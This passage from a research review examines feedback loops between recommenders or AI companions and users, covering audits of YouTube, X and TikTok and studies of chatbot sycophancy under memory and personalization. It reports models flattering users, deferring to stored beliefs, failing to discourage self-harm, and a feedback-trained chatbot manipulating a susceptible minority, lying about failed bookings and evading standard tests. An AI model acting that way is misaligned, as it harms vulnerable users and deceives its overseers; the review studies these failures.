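Most of these results depend on the assumption that people's interests reinforce themselves, so part of the conclusion is assumed from the start. Removing that assumption is one way to test how much it affects the results.

*The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2018) models a reader whose opinion lies between −1 and 1. Each new opinion is a weighted average of the reader's original view, current view and the latest article, which argues for either −1 or +1. Articles on both sides have equal influence, whether or not the reader clicks on them. But the reader clicks more often on agreeable articles, and the recommender learns from the clicks. Opinions still become more extreme, but the original view limits how far they move. If a reader starts at 0.1, gives the original view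 and new articles equal weight, and only ever receives articles for +1, the reader's opinion settles at 0.55. If a tenth of the articles argue for −1 instead, it settles around an average of 0.45.

De Pasquale and colleagues remove the anchor. Their user's opinion lies between 0 and 1 and moves part of the way towards each recommendation. The recommender sends content at 1 to anyone above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else. If the user moves a tenth of the way each time, someone who starts at 0.51 reaches 0.83 after ten recommendations and 0.98 after thirty, while someone who starts at 0.49 moves just as far in the other direction. Replacing a fifth of the recommendations with random ones keeps opinions only slightly away from the extremes. The average recommendation to someone above 0.5 is then 0.9, so their opinion hovers around that level. The random recommendations also reduce engagement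 in this model, which assumes that people engage most with what they agree with. De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes engage with content because it enrages them.

So a runaway loop doesn't require self-reinforcing users, but one side of the loop still has to amplify what it receives. In this model the recommender does this, by responding to a slight leaning with the most extreme content available. If the recommender had matched the user's current opinion exactly, the opinion would never have moved.

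Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, examine when a recommender would come to do this by pursuing its own objective. Their users have anchors and would settle if left alone. The recommender gets a reward when its content agrees with users' opinions, and the reward is larger when both are more extreme. It also pays penalties for strong recommendations, polarized opinions and moving users away from where they would otherwise settle. Leaving aside a further penalty on content far from the user's current opinion, and with equal weights for all users and topics, the condition that guarantees a well-behaved solution is

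e² < 4r(p + h),

where e is the weight on engagement and r, p and h are the weights on the three penalties, in the order listed. If engagement weighs too much, the guarantee disappears, and some of the resulting systems are unstable even though the users are anchored. This can happen because the model sets no limit on how extreme a recommendation can be. In the model of Rossi and colleagues, no article goes beyond +1 or −1, so opinions can't either. *Pathological Regimes* also assumes that the recommender can observe opinions directly, whereas a real one has to infer them from behaviour.

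Self-reinforcing interests don't make a runaway loop inevitable either. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, assume that people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike. Showing one item repeatedly moves the user's preferences completely towards it or completely away from it. But a recommender that knows the user's initial preferences can choose a mix of items whose effects nearly cancel out, as long as the available content is varied enough. Preferences then stay close to where they began, and the user still gets content that suits them. This limits drift more precisely than exploration, which chooses items at random rather than to keep preferences in place, but it requires a good measurement of the user's initial preferences.

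Later theory has not settled how common the self-reinforcing case is. Tang, Huang and Sang (2025), in *When Algorithms Mirror Minds*, prove that recommendations become less diverse over time, and in their simulations more personalization reduced diversity further. But they also build in confirmation bias, the tendency to favour what fits one's existing views. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, simulated a large population and found that many kinds of content did little to change opinions. By contrast, in an earlier simulation by Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, users narrow their choices without any recommender. Recommendations make each user's choices more varied, but make different users more alike.

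These disagreements are hard to resolve because researchers measure different things. In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) tried to replicate a well-known simulation in which recommenders made users more alike than an ideal system would. They first compared users with similar true preferences, whereas the original compared users the algorithm identified as similar. The difference was one line of code among hundreds, but it reversed the conclusion for some algorithms.

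Exact thresholds need the same caution. *Between-User Collapse Under Popularity-Biased Feedback* (2026) derives a threshold between conditions in which a recommender's internal descriptions of its users grow more alike and conditions in which they spread apart. In an artificial test that met every assumption of the theory, the descriptions grew more alike where the theory predicted they would. But they were also still growing more alike after a million steps in conditions where it predicted they would spread apart. At settings that a real service could use, the effect made no measurable difference to the recommendations.

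## Did runaway loops appear on real platforms, and do the lessons carry over to conversation?

The simulations show what could happen if users and recommenders respond to each other strongly enough. Most evidence on whether they do in practice comes from YouTube and X (formerly Twitter).

The popular version of the worry dates from 2018, when Zeynep Tufekci wrote in *The New York Times* that YouTube seemed to "constantly up the stakes". *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) recounts her examples, which ranged from Trump rallies that led to white supremacist rants to jogging videos that led to ultramarathons. Liu, Hu and colleagues distinguish this "rabbit hole", where content becomes more extreme, from a filter bubble, where content stays on the viewer's side without escalating.

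### Why obedient bots found more extreme paths than people did

Researchers first tested for runaway loops with sock puppets, automated accounts that watch a few videos on a theme and then follow the recommendations. Several of these audits found that the recommendations led to increasingly partisan, conspiratorial or false content. But studies of real browsing records found that people mostly reached extreme videos by other routes, such as links on other websites. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) examines why an algorithm that favours extreme content would not drive people to consume it.

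One set of simulations had 600 users and 600 items on five topics, ranging from far left to far right. Each item had a fixed value to each user, and the items at the two extremes appealed strongly to only a few people. The recommender suggested 20 new items based on the choices of the ten users with the most similar histories. In one of the simulations, a new user picked among the 20 at random, as an obedient bot might. Extreme items became more common among the recommendations wherever the user started. For users who started with one far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% in 20 steps.

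In the other simulation, where users were more likely to pick items they valued, they chose extreme items no more often than they would have from the whole catalogue without a recommender. The obedient bot exaggerates the problem because it accepts items that few real users in its position would want, and the recommender counts each acceptance as a sign of interest. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues expect the same pattern for any topic with a small audience, such as Japanese carpentry, so it isn't specific to politics.

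The simulation used one set of parameters, and its creators compare it to an existence proof. It shows that a simple mechanism can reconcile the two kinds of study, not that this is what happened on YouTube. It also keeps users' tastes fixed, so it can't show whether recommendations change them. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) offers some support from records of what people actually consumed. Personalized recommenders suggested less material with content warnings, such as gore or pornography, than users' own histories would predict. Recommending popular or random items produced more of it.

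Bots that watch whatever a platform recommends don't always produce a runaway loop. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 week-long tests on TikTok, where users have less control over what comes next. Each partisan account watched up to 400 videos favouring one party on the first day, then watched what the main feed served for six days. Political content jumped after the first day and then declined as the account watched more, though it stayed well above the level for accounts that hadn't watched the partisan videos first.

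Over the 27 weeks before the election, the partisan accounts received more and more content from their own side. This increase must have had a cause other than escalation, because the researchers created new accounts every week, so no account had a history that could build up over those months. Perhaps what people were posting changed as the election approached, or the platform itself changed.

### Separating YouTube's influence from the viewer's

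Auditors also need to know what the same person would have watched without the recommendations. To estimate this, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, gave several bots the same viewing history and then let them diverge. They selected 125 histories from the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans. Of these, 32 came from people who watched mainly centrist news and 93 from people who watched far-right channels to varying degrees.

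Four bots watched the first 60 videos in a real person's viewing history, so YouTube had the same information about each. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in that history. The other three each followed a different rule for choosing videos: the top recommendation beside the current video, a random one from that sidebar, or a random one from the homepage. If YouTube were pulling people towards extremes, the bots that followed its recommendations should have ended up with more partisan videos than the bot that copied the person.

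Bots that followed YouTube's recommendations ended up watching less partisan videos than the real users whose histories they shared. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers, and recommendations did not become more or less extreme as the bots kept watching. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also found that people who had just watched several far-right videos close together went on to watch more partisan content than their matching bots. The burst therefore predicted later viewing because the person's interest had changed, not because YouTube's algorithm responded too strongly to it.

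A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube stops responding to an old interest. Bots copied the viewing of far-right users for 30 or 120 videos, then switched to a centrist's history. Within about 30 videos of switching, the sidebar showed almost no far-right content, regardless of the length of the earlier history. The homepage changed more slowly, especially after the longer history. In the two-variable model, the sidebar has low carry-over and the homepage has higher carry-over, even though both are part of YouTube.

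These results describe YouTube after 2019, when the company changed its recommender to reduce borderline content, and nobody can now test the older version. The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days. More seriously, the "real" history already includes whatever effect YouTube had on that person's tastes. If years of recommendations had increased someone's interest in far-right videos, this method would count that interest as the person's own preference. It shows that the recommender wasn't moving ahead of users' existing tastes, but not how they developed those tastes.

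### What feeds amplify

Evidence from X (then Twitter) is less reassuring about the platform's side of the loop. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten posts chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking, which favours posts the user will probably like, reply to or linger on. They also collected the ten latest posts from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated both sets in random order.

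The ranked posts expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (based on how much the chronological posts varied), and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. They also made readers feel angrier and think worse of those opponents. The chronological posts already reflected whom users had chosen to follow, so the difference shows that the ranking amplified anger and hostility beyond that choice. Users rated the ranked political posts as less worth seeing than the chronological ones, although Twitter's own tests had found that the ranking kept people on the platform longer.

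*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content* captures a single moment, so it can't show whether reading angry posts led to angrier feeds later. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, suggest how it could. The 715 American users they studied tended to follow accounts that expressed values the users shared (average correlation 0.30), but the ranking favoured values the users did not share (−0.15). X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Someone who argues with posts they hate could therefore see more of them, argue more, and so on.

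Epstein and colleagues call this a possible runaway loop and say it still needs a causal test. Their data on participants' own likes, reposts and replies are limited to just 961 actions from 149 people. The idea is still useful because exposure and anger could rise together without any change in the user's beliefs.

### Do feeds change people?

A loop also needs people to respond to what they see. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. They changed the feeds of 1,256 X users during the 2024 election campaign, without X's help. Participants installed a browser extension that used a language model to spot posts expressing hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. After three days without changes, the extension spent a week moving such posts down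 the feed for some participants and inserting more of them for others. Control groups kept their usual feeds.

Feelings towards the other party, rated from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), rose by 2.1 points among people who saw less hostility and fell by 2.5 among those who saw more. Anger and sadness changed by about four or five points out of 100 in short surveys inside the feed, but the survey after the experiment found no clear emotional effect. Changes in attitudes towards the other party therefore seem to have carried over more than changes in anger.

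Users' effect on the feed looked weaker. Neither group significantly changed how often it liked or shared posts or how long it stayed on X, and hostile political posts attracted no more engagement than milder political ones. A feed that follows engagement would then have had little new to respond to. However, Piccardi and colleagues could detect only fairly large changes in engagement. Their extension also controlled how much hostility people saw, so the experiment measured how the feed affected users without letting users' reactions change that exposure.

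Liu and colleagues came closer to a complete loop. They built a video site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments on it with a total of 8,883 people. In three of them, participants watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose each next video from four recommendations. Some participants got two recommendations that agreed with the video they had just watched and two that disagreed, while others got three that agreed and one that disagreed. Sessions averaged 23 minutes.

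Liberals with slanted recommendations chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than liberals with balanced recommendations, and conservatives shifted towards conservative videos by 12 points. But random choices would also have produced a shift of about 12 points, so these shifts could have occurred without any growth in appetite for such videos. Nearly all the effects on opinions were too small to distinguish from zero. The exceptions were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05, on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), in a single experiment on the minimum wage.

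The fourth experiment tested the rabbit hole effect directly by showing people fixed sequences of videos. Sequences that became more extreme had no more effect on opinions than those that stayed at the same level. Liu and colleagues had to construct the escalating sequences because YouTube's actual recommendations after extreme videos were slightly more moderate.

### What a short null result cannot exclude

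These experiments rule out large, immediate effects on most people, which some critics had confidently predicted. They provide much less evidence about small effects that accumulate. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one session moves opinion by 0.01, too little for Liu and colleagues to detect reliably. If 95% of the shift survives until the next session, a daily habit would eventually add up to 0.2, a fifth of the scale. If only half survives, the total never exceeds 0.02. The long-run effect depends on both the gain and the carry-over, but a short experiment puts an upper bound on the gain and leaves the carry-over almost unknown.

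Averages can also hide a susceptible minority. If one person in a hundred moved by half the scale and nobody else moved, the average would change by only 0.005. Liu and colleagues designed their first three experiments to detect changes of 0.02 to 0.04. They acknowledge that they can't rule out a small vulnerable group, and they had trouble recruiting enough people even for the experiments they ran.

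The slant in their experiments also could not grow, because the site offered three agreeing videos and one disagreeing video whether the participant had chosen one partisan video or four. A real recommender might respond more strongly as evidence of an interest builds up. The recommendations also came from YouTube's general network, not each participant's viewing history, so they lacked the continuous personalization that the worry is about.

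The experiment may also start too late. Milli and colleagues cite research on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on hostility between parties, measured between two weeks and three months after the start, but its participants had already used ranked feeds for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested switching in both directions by randomly assigning American users to X's ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. According to Nature Asia, 4,965 people took part.

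*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* reports that people who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more and adopted more conservative opinions. For example, they became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had little effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking was turned off. Anyone who tested only the removal of the algorithm could have concluded that it had no effect.

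This persistence is not a runaway loop. X's ranking promoted conservative content, so the effect looks more like a constant push in one direction than an amplification of each person's own views, and Gauthier and colleagues found no detectable change in which party people identified with. But it does show how a system can leave behind something, in this case a list of accounts, that continues to have an effect without the system.

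Studies also disagree partly because they use different methods. *Consensus or conflict?*, a review of 60 articles, found that simulations generally show more potential for polarization than experiments with real users, whose effects depend on the circumstances. Audits show that platforms sort people into groups, but not necessarily that anyone's ideology changes over time. Simulations can run a complete loop for thousands of steps, but researchers choose the gains. Field experiments measure real gains, usually over a short period and in only one direction. On this evidence, some recommenders amplify hostile or partisan material and some feeds change attitudes, but no experiment has tracked a recommender and its users escalating each other without settling.

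### From choosing content to writing it

A companion differs from a feed in ways that could strengthen the loop. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, call this "feedback-loop tightening", meaning a closer connection between what a system observes, how it adapts and how it then influences the user. They point to four features of conversational AI: it generates its content, interprets what users mean, can remember users between sessions and takes part in many areas of their lives. They present tightening as a hypothesis, not a measured difference in effect, so each part of the comparison needs separate examination.

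Recommenders often find existing items through other people with similar tastes. In Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' simulation, the small audience for extreme items helped keep them out of most users' recommendations. A companion can write something new without relying on existing items or similar users. If someone suspects that their neighbours are spying on them, it can write a supporting argument about those particular neighbours, or a gentle doubt that fits the person's circumstances. A catalogue is unlikely to contain either. Generating text therefore gives a companion more ways both to strengthen a suspicion and to ease it, and the model's training affects which it does.

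Video platforms also have a limited supply of extreme material. Once a viewer has reached the most extreme videos on a topic, the next recommendation may well be milder, as Liu and colleagues found on YouTube. In a conversation, the companion can always generate another implication of a theory or another chapter of a role-play. The remaining limits include the user's patience and what the model refuses to write. New text isn't necessarily novel, though, and a user can get bored with repeated compliments.

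Conversation also gives the system richer information than clicks do. A click may mean interest, disgust or a slip of the thumb, whereas someone who tells a companion that they are afraid of being abandoned has revealed why certain replies will affect them. Li and colleagues note that such information can improve advice but also expose a vulnerability. More accurate information sped up the loop in Jiang and colleagues' simulations, but it would not necessarily do so with real people. *Toward a recursive process model of problematic short-form video use* describes a one-year study of new users of a video platform. Their viewing became more uniform over time, but more accurate personalization did not necessarily make the narrowing worse.

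Communicating in words can also remove some of the errors that drive loops on feeds. X's ranking may count an angry reply as a reason to show more of the same, whereas a language model can usually detect the anger. A user can also tell a companion to stop agreeing with everything, which a click can't express, though whether the change lasts depends on the companion's training and memory.

The largest difference may be that a companion answers the user directly, normally with a single reply. Liu and colleagues' participants chose from four videos and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' simulated users from 20 items, and in the simulation this choice limited extreme content. A companion's user can reject a reply only after reading it, when it is already part of the conversation that shapes the next one. In this respect the user is closer to the obedient bot than to the YouTube viewer, except that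 the user's next message can change the conversation's direction.

A chatbot can also supply the negative feedback that a feed lacks, by disagreeing or asking for evidence. But the chatbot is itself part of the loop, and this check can fail, as it did when Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT for reality checks. Other people are also less likely to intervene. Li and colleagues point out that many people can inspect a public post, but usually only the user and the provider can see a tailored conversation.

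### Which lessons apply to companions

The main lesson that carries over to conversation is that obediently following a system's suggestions is a poor way to find out what it does to people. Obedient bots exaggerated escalation on YouTube, and a simulated user that accepts every suggestion from a companion would probably do the same. Behavior and belief also need to be measured separately, since Liu and colleagues found changes in viewing with hardly any change in opinion. The experiment on X is a reason to check what remains after a feature is turned off. Like the list of followed accounts on X, a companion's stored notes could have a lasting effect, by bringing back a belief even after the company had made the model less flattering.

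Asking users what they want may not solve the problem either. When Milli and colleagues reordered posts by users' stated preferences, anger and partisan hostility declined, mostly because the reordering removed posts by political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Similarly, someone who asks for a supportive companion might get one that is pleasant and calm but no more willing to disagree with them.

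The reassuring numbers from YouTube do not carry over to conversations with AI companions, because they depend on a particular recommender, a catalogue made by other people, and viewers who could pick something else. The method would also have to change. A bot can replay a person's viewing history whatever YouTube recommends, because each video still makes sense by itself, but a recorded chat message answers one particular reply and may not fit a different one. Testing how a conversation would have gone with different replies therefore requires a user who can respond to them.

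Nobody can infer from feeds whether the four features that Li and colleagues describe raise the gain in conversation, or by how much. A companion company could investigate this by borrowing a design from Netflix. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a small fraction of members kept an older version of the recommender while everyone else received a long series of improvements. The companion company could withhold new memory features from a randomly chosen group for several months, then compare that group with other users, along with the replies each group received. This would measure the total effect of memory on real people. To measure how much of that effect came from mutual influence, the company would also have to vary how strongly the companion responded to each user.

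## Does personalization make a companion amplify what the user brings?

Laboratory tests can isolate one side of the loop, the user's influence on the companion (the gain d in the two-variable model). Researchers give a model the same message with and without information about the person who sent it, then compare the replies.

Most of these studies count how often a reply agrees with the user when it should have corrected or questioned them. A companion that agrees more readily returns more of whatever the user brings, so a higher count suggests a higher d. But measuring d itself would require sending messages of varying intensity and scoring the replies on the same scale.

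### Two weeks of real conversation

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), Jain, Park and colleagues asked 38 American students to use a chatbot for two weeks as they would any other. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT 4.1 Mini and kept everything in one continuous conversation, in which each student sent an average of 90 messages. Jain and colleagues then gave five models these conversation histories, followed by a new request for advice.

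The requests came from ten posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten cases, the forum had decided that the poster had behaved badly. A separate model classified a reply as sycophantic only if it didn't even hint that the user had done something wrong. The models answered with no history, with the student's full conversation, or with a memory profile that a model had extracted from it. The changes below are in percentage points.

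| Model | Sycophantic replies, no history | Change with full conversation | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

Oddly, a short profile had a larger effect than the whole conversation it summarized. This is probably because the profile came with an instruction to personalize the reply, which Jain and colleagues suspect mattered more than the information. Two other results support them. Text that had nothing to do with the student also raised agreement in three of the models, by 5 to 15 points. And in the two models they checked, agreement didn't depend on how accurately the model could describe the student's personality. So the models had become more agreeable in general,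 rather than using each student's information to work out what would please that student.

Jain and colleagues also tested whether a model mirrors the user's viewpoint, which is different from agreeing with the user. A model can explain an immigration policy in a conservative user's terms without endorsing any claim the user has made. The students read pairs of political explanations, one written with their history and one without, and rated how closely each matched their own views on a four-point scale. On average, history made no significant difference. But explanations were rated a quarter to half a point closer when the model could describe the student's politics very accurately than when it couldn't guess them at all.

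Mirroring therefore depends on information about the user, while agreement apparently doesn't. Agreement feeds back what the user said in today's message. Mirroring can also bring back a view from last week that the user hasn't mentioned since, so it is partly carry-over.

The study has gaps. Companies don't reveal how their memory features work, so Jain and colleagues had to build their own. They also had to drop 38% of the real histories for Llama 4 Scout because the model answered with gibberish. GPT 5.1, the newest model in the test, showed no significant change with either kind of history. Ashia Wilson, one of the researchers, told Zewe in *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* that sycophancy tended to go up but "it didn't always increase".

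### When stored beliefs meet neutral questions

The largest effects of memory come from tests designed to find them. For *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 cases, each combining stored notes about a fictional user with a question whose answer shouldn't depend on the user's beliefs. They gave each case to 18 models three times and counted a failure if any of the three replies clearly deferred to the stored beliefs. The median failure rate was about 97%. When they asked five of the models the same questions without the notes, their average failure rate was about 30%.

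These figures don't measure how often memory misleads a chatbot in ordinary use, because Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search that kept the cases most likely to make models fail. Counting the worst of three replies also raises the failure rate. GPT-5.2, the best performer, failed 59% of cases by that rule but 36% with a single reply. The comparison between memory on and memory off is more informative because the questions were the same. It may understate the difference, though. The model that judged the replies was given the notes in both conditions, so it could have marked a memory-off reply as deferring to a belief that the reply matched only by chance.

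Pulipaka and colleagues also swapped the notes between cases at random. Failure rates on a sample of 50 cases fell to between 6% and 42%, depending on the model. This suggests that the content of the notes matters, not just their presence, although a stranger's beliefs would seldom be very relevant to the question anyway.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) separate these influences more carefully in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. Agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophantic, so they labelled the claim in each of 3,298 test messages as false, contested or impossible to verify, and counted only agreement that the claim didn't warrant. Each message suited a particular fictional user. The researchers ran 14 models on the messages, varying the material that came before each message.

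| What the model read before the message | Change in undue agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Profile of the matching user | +6.97 |
| Matching profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.53 |
| Matching profile, then long maths, science and coding text | +2.42 |
| Long personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Profile of a different user | little change |
| Long maths, science and coding text only | −1.45 |

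A profile that fits the user raises agreement the most, though less when a lot of text separates it from the message. Personal conversation also raises agreement by a smaller amount, even when it belongs to a different fictional user. So part of the increase comes from information about the user and part from social context in general. Long text by itself didn't raise agreement here, unlike in Jain and colleagues' test. Their unrelated text consisted of ordinary chatbot conversations, whereas the technical questions and answers used here may lead a model to stay exact.

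The matching profile raised undue agreement in all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. The choice of model can therefore matter more than whether the product has a memory.

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, among the questions on which user information produced sycophancy, 57.8% showed it for at least three quarters of the fictional users and only 5.5% for a quarter or fewer. This is hard to reconcile with the tiny effect of a mismatched profile in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test. Perhaps a profile has much effect only when it believably fits the message, and many different people could plausibly ask a general question.

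The result closest to a measurement of the gain comes from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who tested models on messages that varied in how open the user seemed to disagreement. With no personal information, the models agreed unduly with 14.0% of messages that welcomed disagreement, 16.6% of those in between, and 34.2% of those that didn't welcome it. If a user became more certain and less open to disagreement over time, a companion that behaved this way would resist less as the need for resistance grew. But the test compared different messages, and no user in it became more certain over time.

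### Adviser or friend

Personalization doesn't always make a model less independent. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models short descriptions of fictional users, with details such as age, work and personality. A judge model then compared each personalized reply with a generic reply to the same message, so a score of 50% means no difference.

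On requests for personal advice, the personalized reply was more emotionally validating than the generic one in 65.8% of pairs, but it accepted the user's view of the problem more readily in only 26.8%. The models used the description to suggest a different diagnosis. On questions from the same Reddit forum that Jain and colleagues used, personalized replies were again warmer but assigned blame about as often as generic ones.

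Jain and colleagues found that profiles made three models much less likely to find fault on such questions. One difference between the studies is that Kelley and Riedl gave no instruction about how to use the description, which is more evidence that the instruction matters. If a company tells its model to tailor everything to the user, that instruction may be causing much of the problem.

In debates the pattern reversed. The model defended an opinion, and the user said that they strongly agreed or disagreed. In 70.4% of pairs, the model was more open to the user's view in the personalized reply. Neutral text with no personal relevance had no such effect. Kelley and Riedl also ran ten-round arguments in which one model, Qwen3 235B, played both sides. The defender gave up its position more often when rebuttals drew on the challenger's supposed personal experience, or when the challenger argued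 for something they wanted now at the expense of their own long-term goal. Simply describing the challenger didn't have this effect.

Kelley and Riedl explain this by the model's role, arguing that an adviser uses personal information to find out what is wrong, while a peer uses it to get along. However, they inferred these roles from the task rather than assigning them, so something else about debates could have made the models yield. The models were also defending opinions the researchers had given them, and yielding on a debatable question isn't always a mistake. If this explanation is right, it matters especially for companions, because the same companion may give job advice and then act as a girlfriend an hour later.

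### What a long history does

The conversations that cause the most concern are much longer than ten rounds. In *DelusionEval*, Moore (2026) had newer models write the next reply in 589 conversation histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. When a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of cases. When the models were given 350 more of the earlier messages, they failed in 41.1% of cases.

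This shows that a long history can weaken a safeguard. But the history includes both the user's messages and the original chatbot's replies, so the result doesn't show whose messages weakened it or separate gain from carry-over. A model's views can also change without any user. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Griffiths, 2025) reports that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion, and that Grok 4's shifted by 27.2% on political issues after it only read texts from the opposing side.

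Alarming content can also make a model more careful. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), models were more likely to intervene with a mildly distressed user if the user was also expressing a delusion (the odds were 1.62 times as high). But in smaller open-source models, 73% to 81% of validating replies were unsafe in conversations with delusions, compared with 28% to 38% in matching conversations that contained only distress. In the loop, a user's delusion therefore triggers damping in some models and gain in others, so no single value of d applies to all AI companions.

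### Learning from users' ratings

In all of these tests, the model's parameters stay fixed and only its input text changes. A company can also train a model on users' reactions, which could build amplification into those parameters.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, to produce more replies that earned a thumbs-up and fewer that earned a thumbs-down. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as going back to drugs. Some of these users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in, while the others rewarded it for sound advice.

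Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and give the rest appropriate advice. The users' backgrounds contained clues to which group they belonged to, and training reinforced whatever worked with each group. In the main version, the clues were signs that a user was gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without those signs. So the same model can have a high gain for a few people and an ordinary gain for everyone else.

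Such a model is hard to detect. When 2% of users were susceptible, it scored the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. Adding safety examples did little to stop the behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but a chatbot that had been lying about failed ticket bookings learned to talk users out of booking instead.

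Williams and colleagues had no real users, kept conversations to one or two exchanges, and decided in advance that some users would reward harmful replies. Their experiment shows that training will find such users if they exist, but not how many there are. They would expect a worse effect in systems such as COPE, which train separate parameters for each user, because the model wouldn't have to infer which kind of user it was talking to.

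Later work suggests that people's ratings favour agreement less than many researchers had assumed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of human ratings. Raters preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but most commonly the two replies were equally agreeable. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. But when users made moral or interpersonal claims that were wrong, raters in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies to their own messages, still favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. For the same kind of claim, raters in a collection that sampled five countries to study differences in values favoured the less agreeable reply by 2.3 points. Thumbs-up buttons in a product are more like Chatbot Arena than like that collection.

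Developers increasingly use AI models instead of people as raters, and the instructions given to these models can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading instructions for 20 desirable values. The instructions for "social harmony" favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained for 1,000 steps on such instructions agreed unduly with 39.9% of test messages, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposite values. This gap had grown from 0.3 points after ten steps to 3 points. But the researchers had picked these 20 values because they seemed likely to cause trouble, and 20 values picked at random had no consistent effect.

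### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known real case of ratings pushing a chatbot towards sycophancy is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

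The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward in training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. It also reported that in some cases a user's stored memory made the sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

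OpenAI's checks before release failed. The model did well on the company's standard tests, but none of them tracked sycophancy. The small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. User approval therefore influenced both the training and the decision to launch. Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site had a similar outer layer of selection, which kept the recommenders that scored best and strengthened their influence on users.

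This loop ran between the company and all its users. Ratings from some people changed the model for everyone, which would raise d in millions of conversations without adapting to any one person. OpenAI's explanation is also an early assessment of its own product, and the company hasn't published an experiment that removes the ratings and keeps the other changes. Withdrawing the update didn't end the problem, since Allan Brooks began his conversation about pi the following month.

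In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised more personalization, so that users could choose how ChatGPT behaves. That could reduce the need for one default personality to suit 500 million weekly users, but it could also let the users who most want agreement ask for it.

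### When the companion makes the first move

Some companions raise the intensity even when the user brings nothing to amplify. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, all of which began when they were between 18 and 25. Most also shared parts of their chats. They had used general chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, and dedicated products such as Replika and Character.AI.

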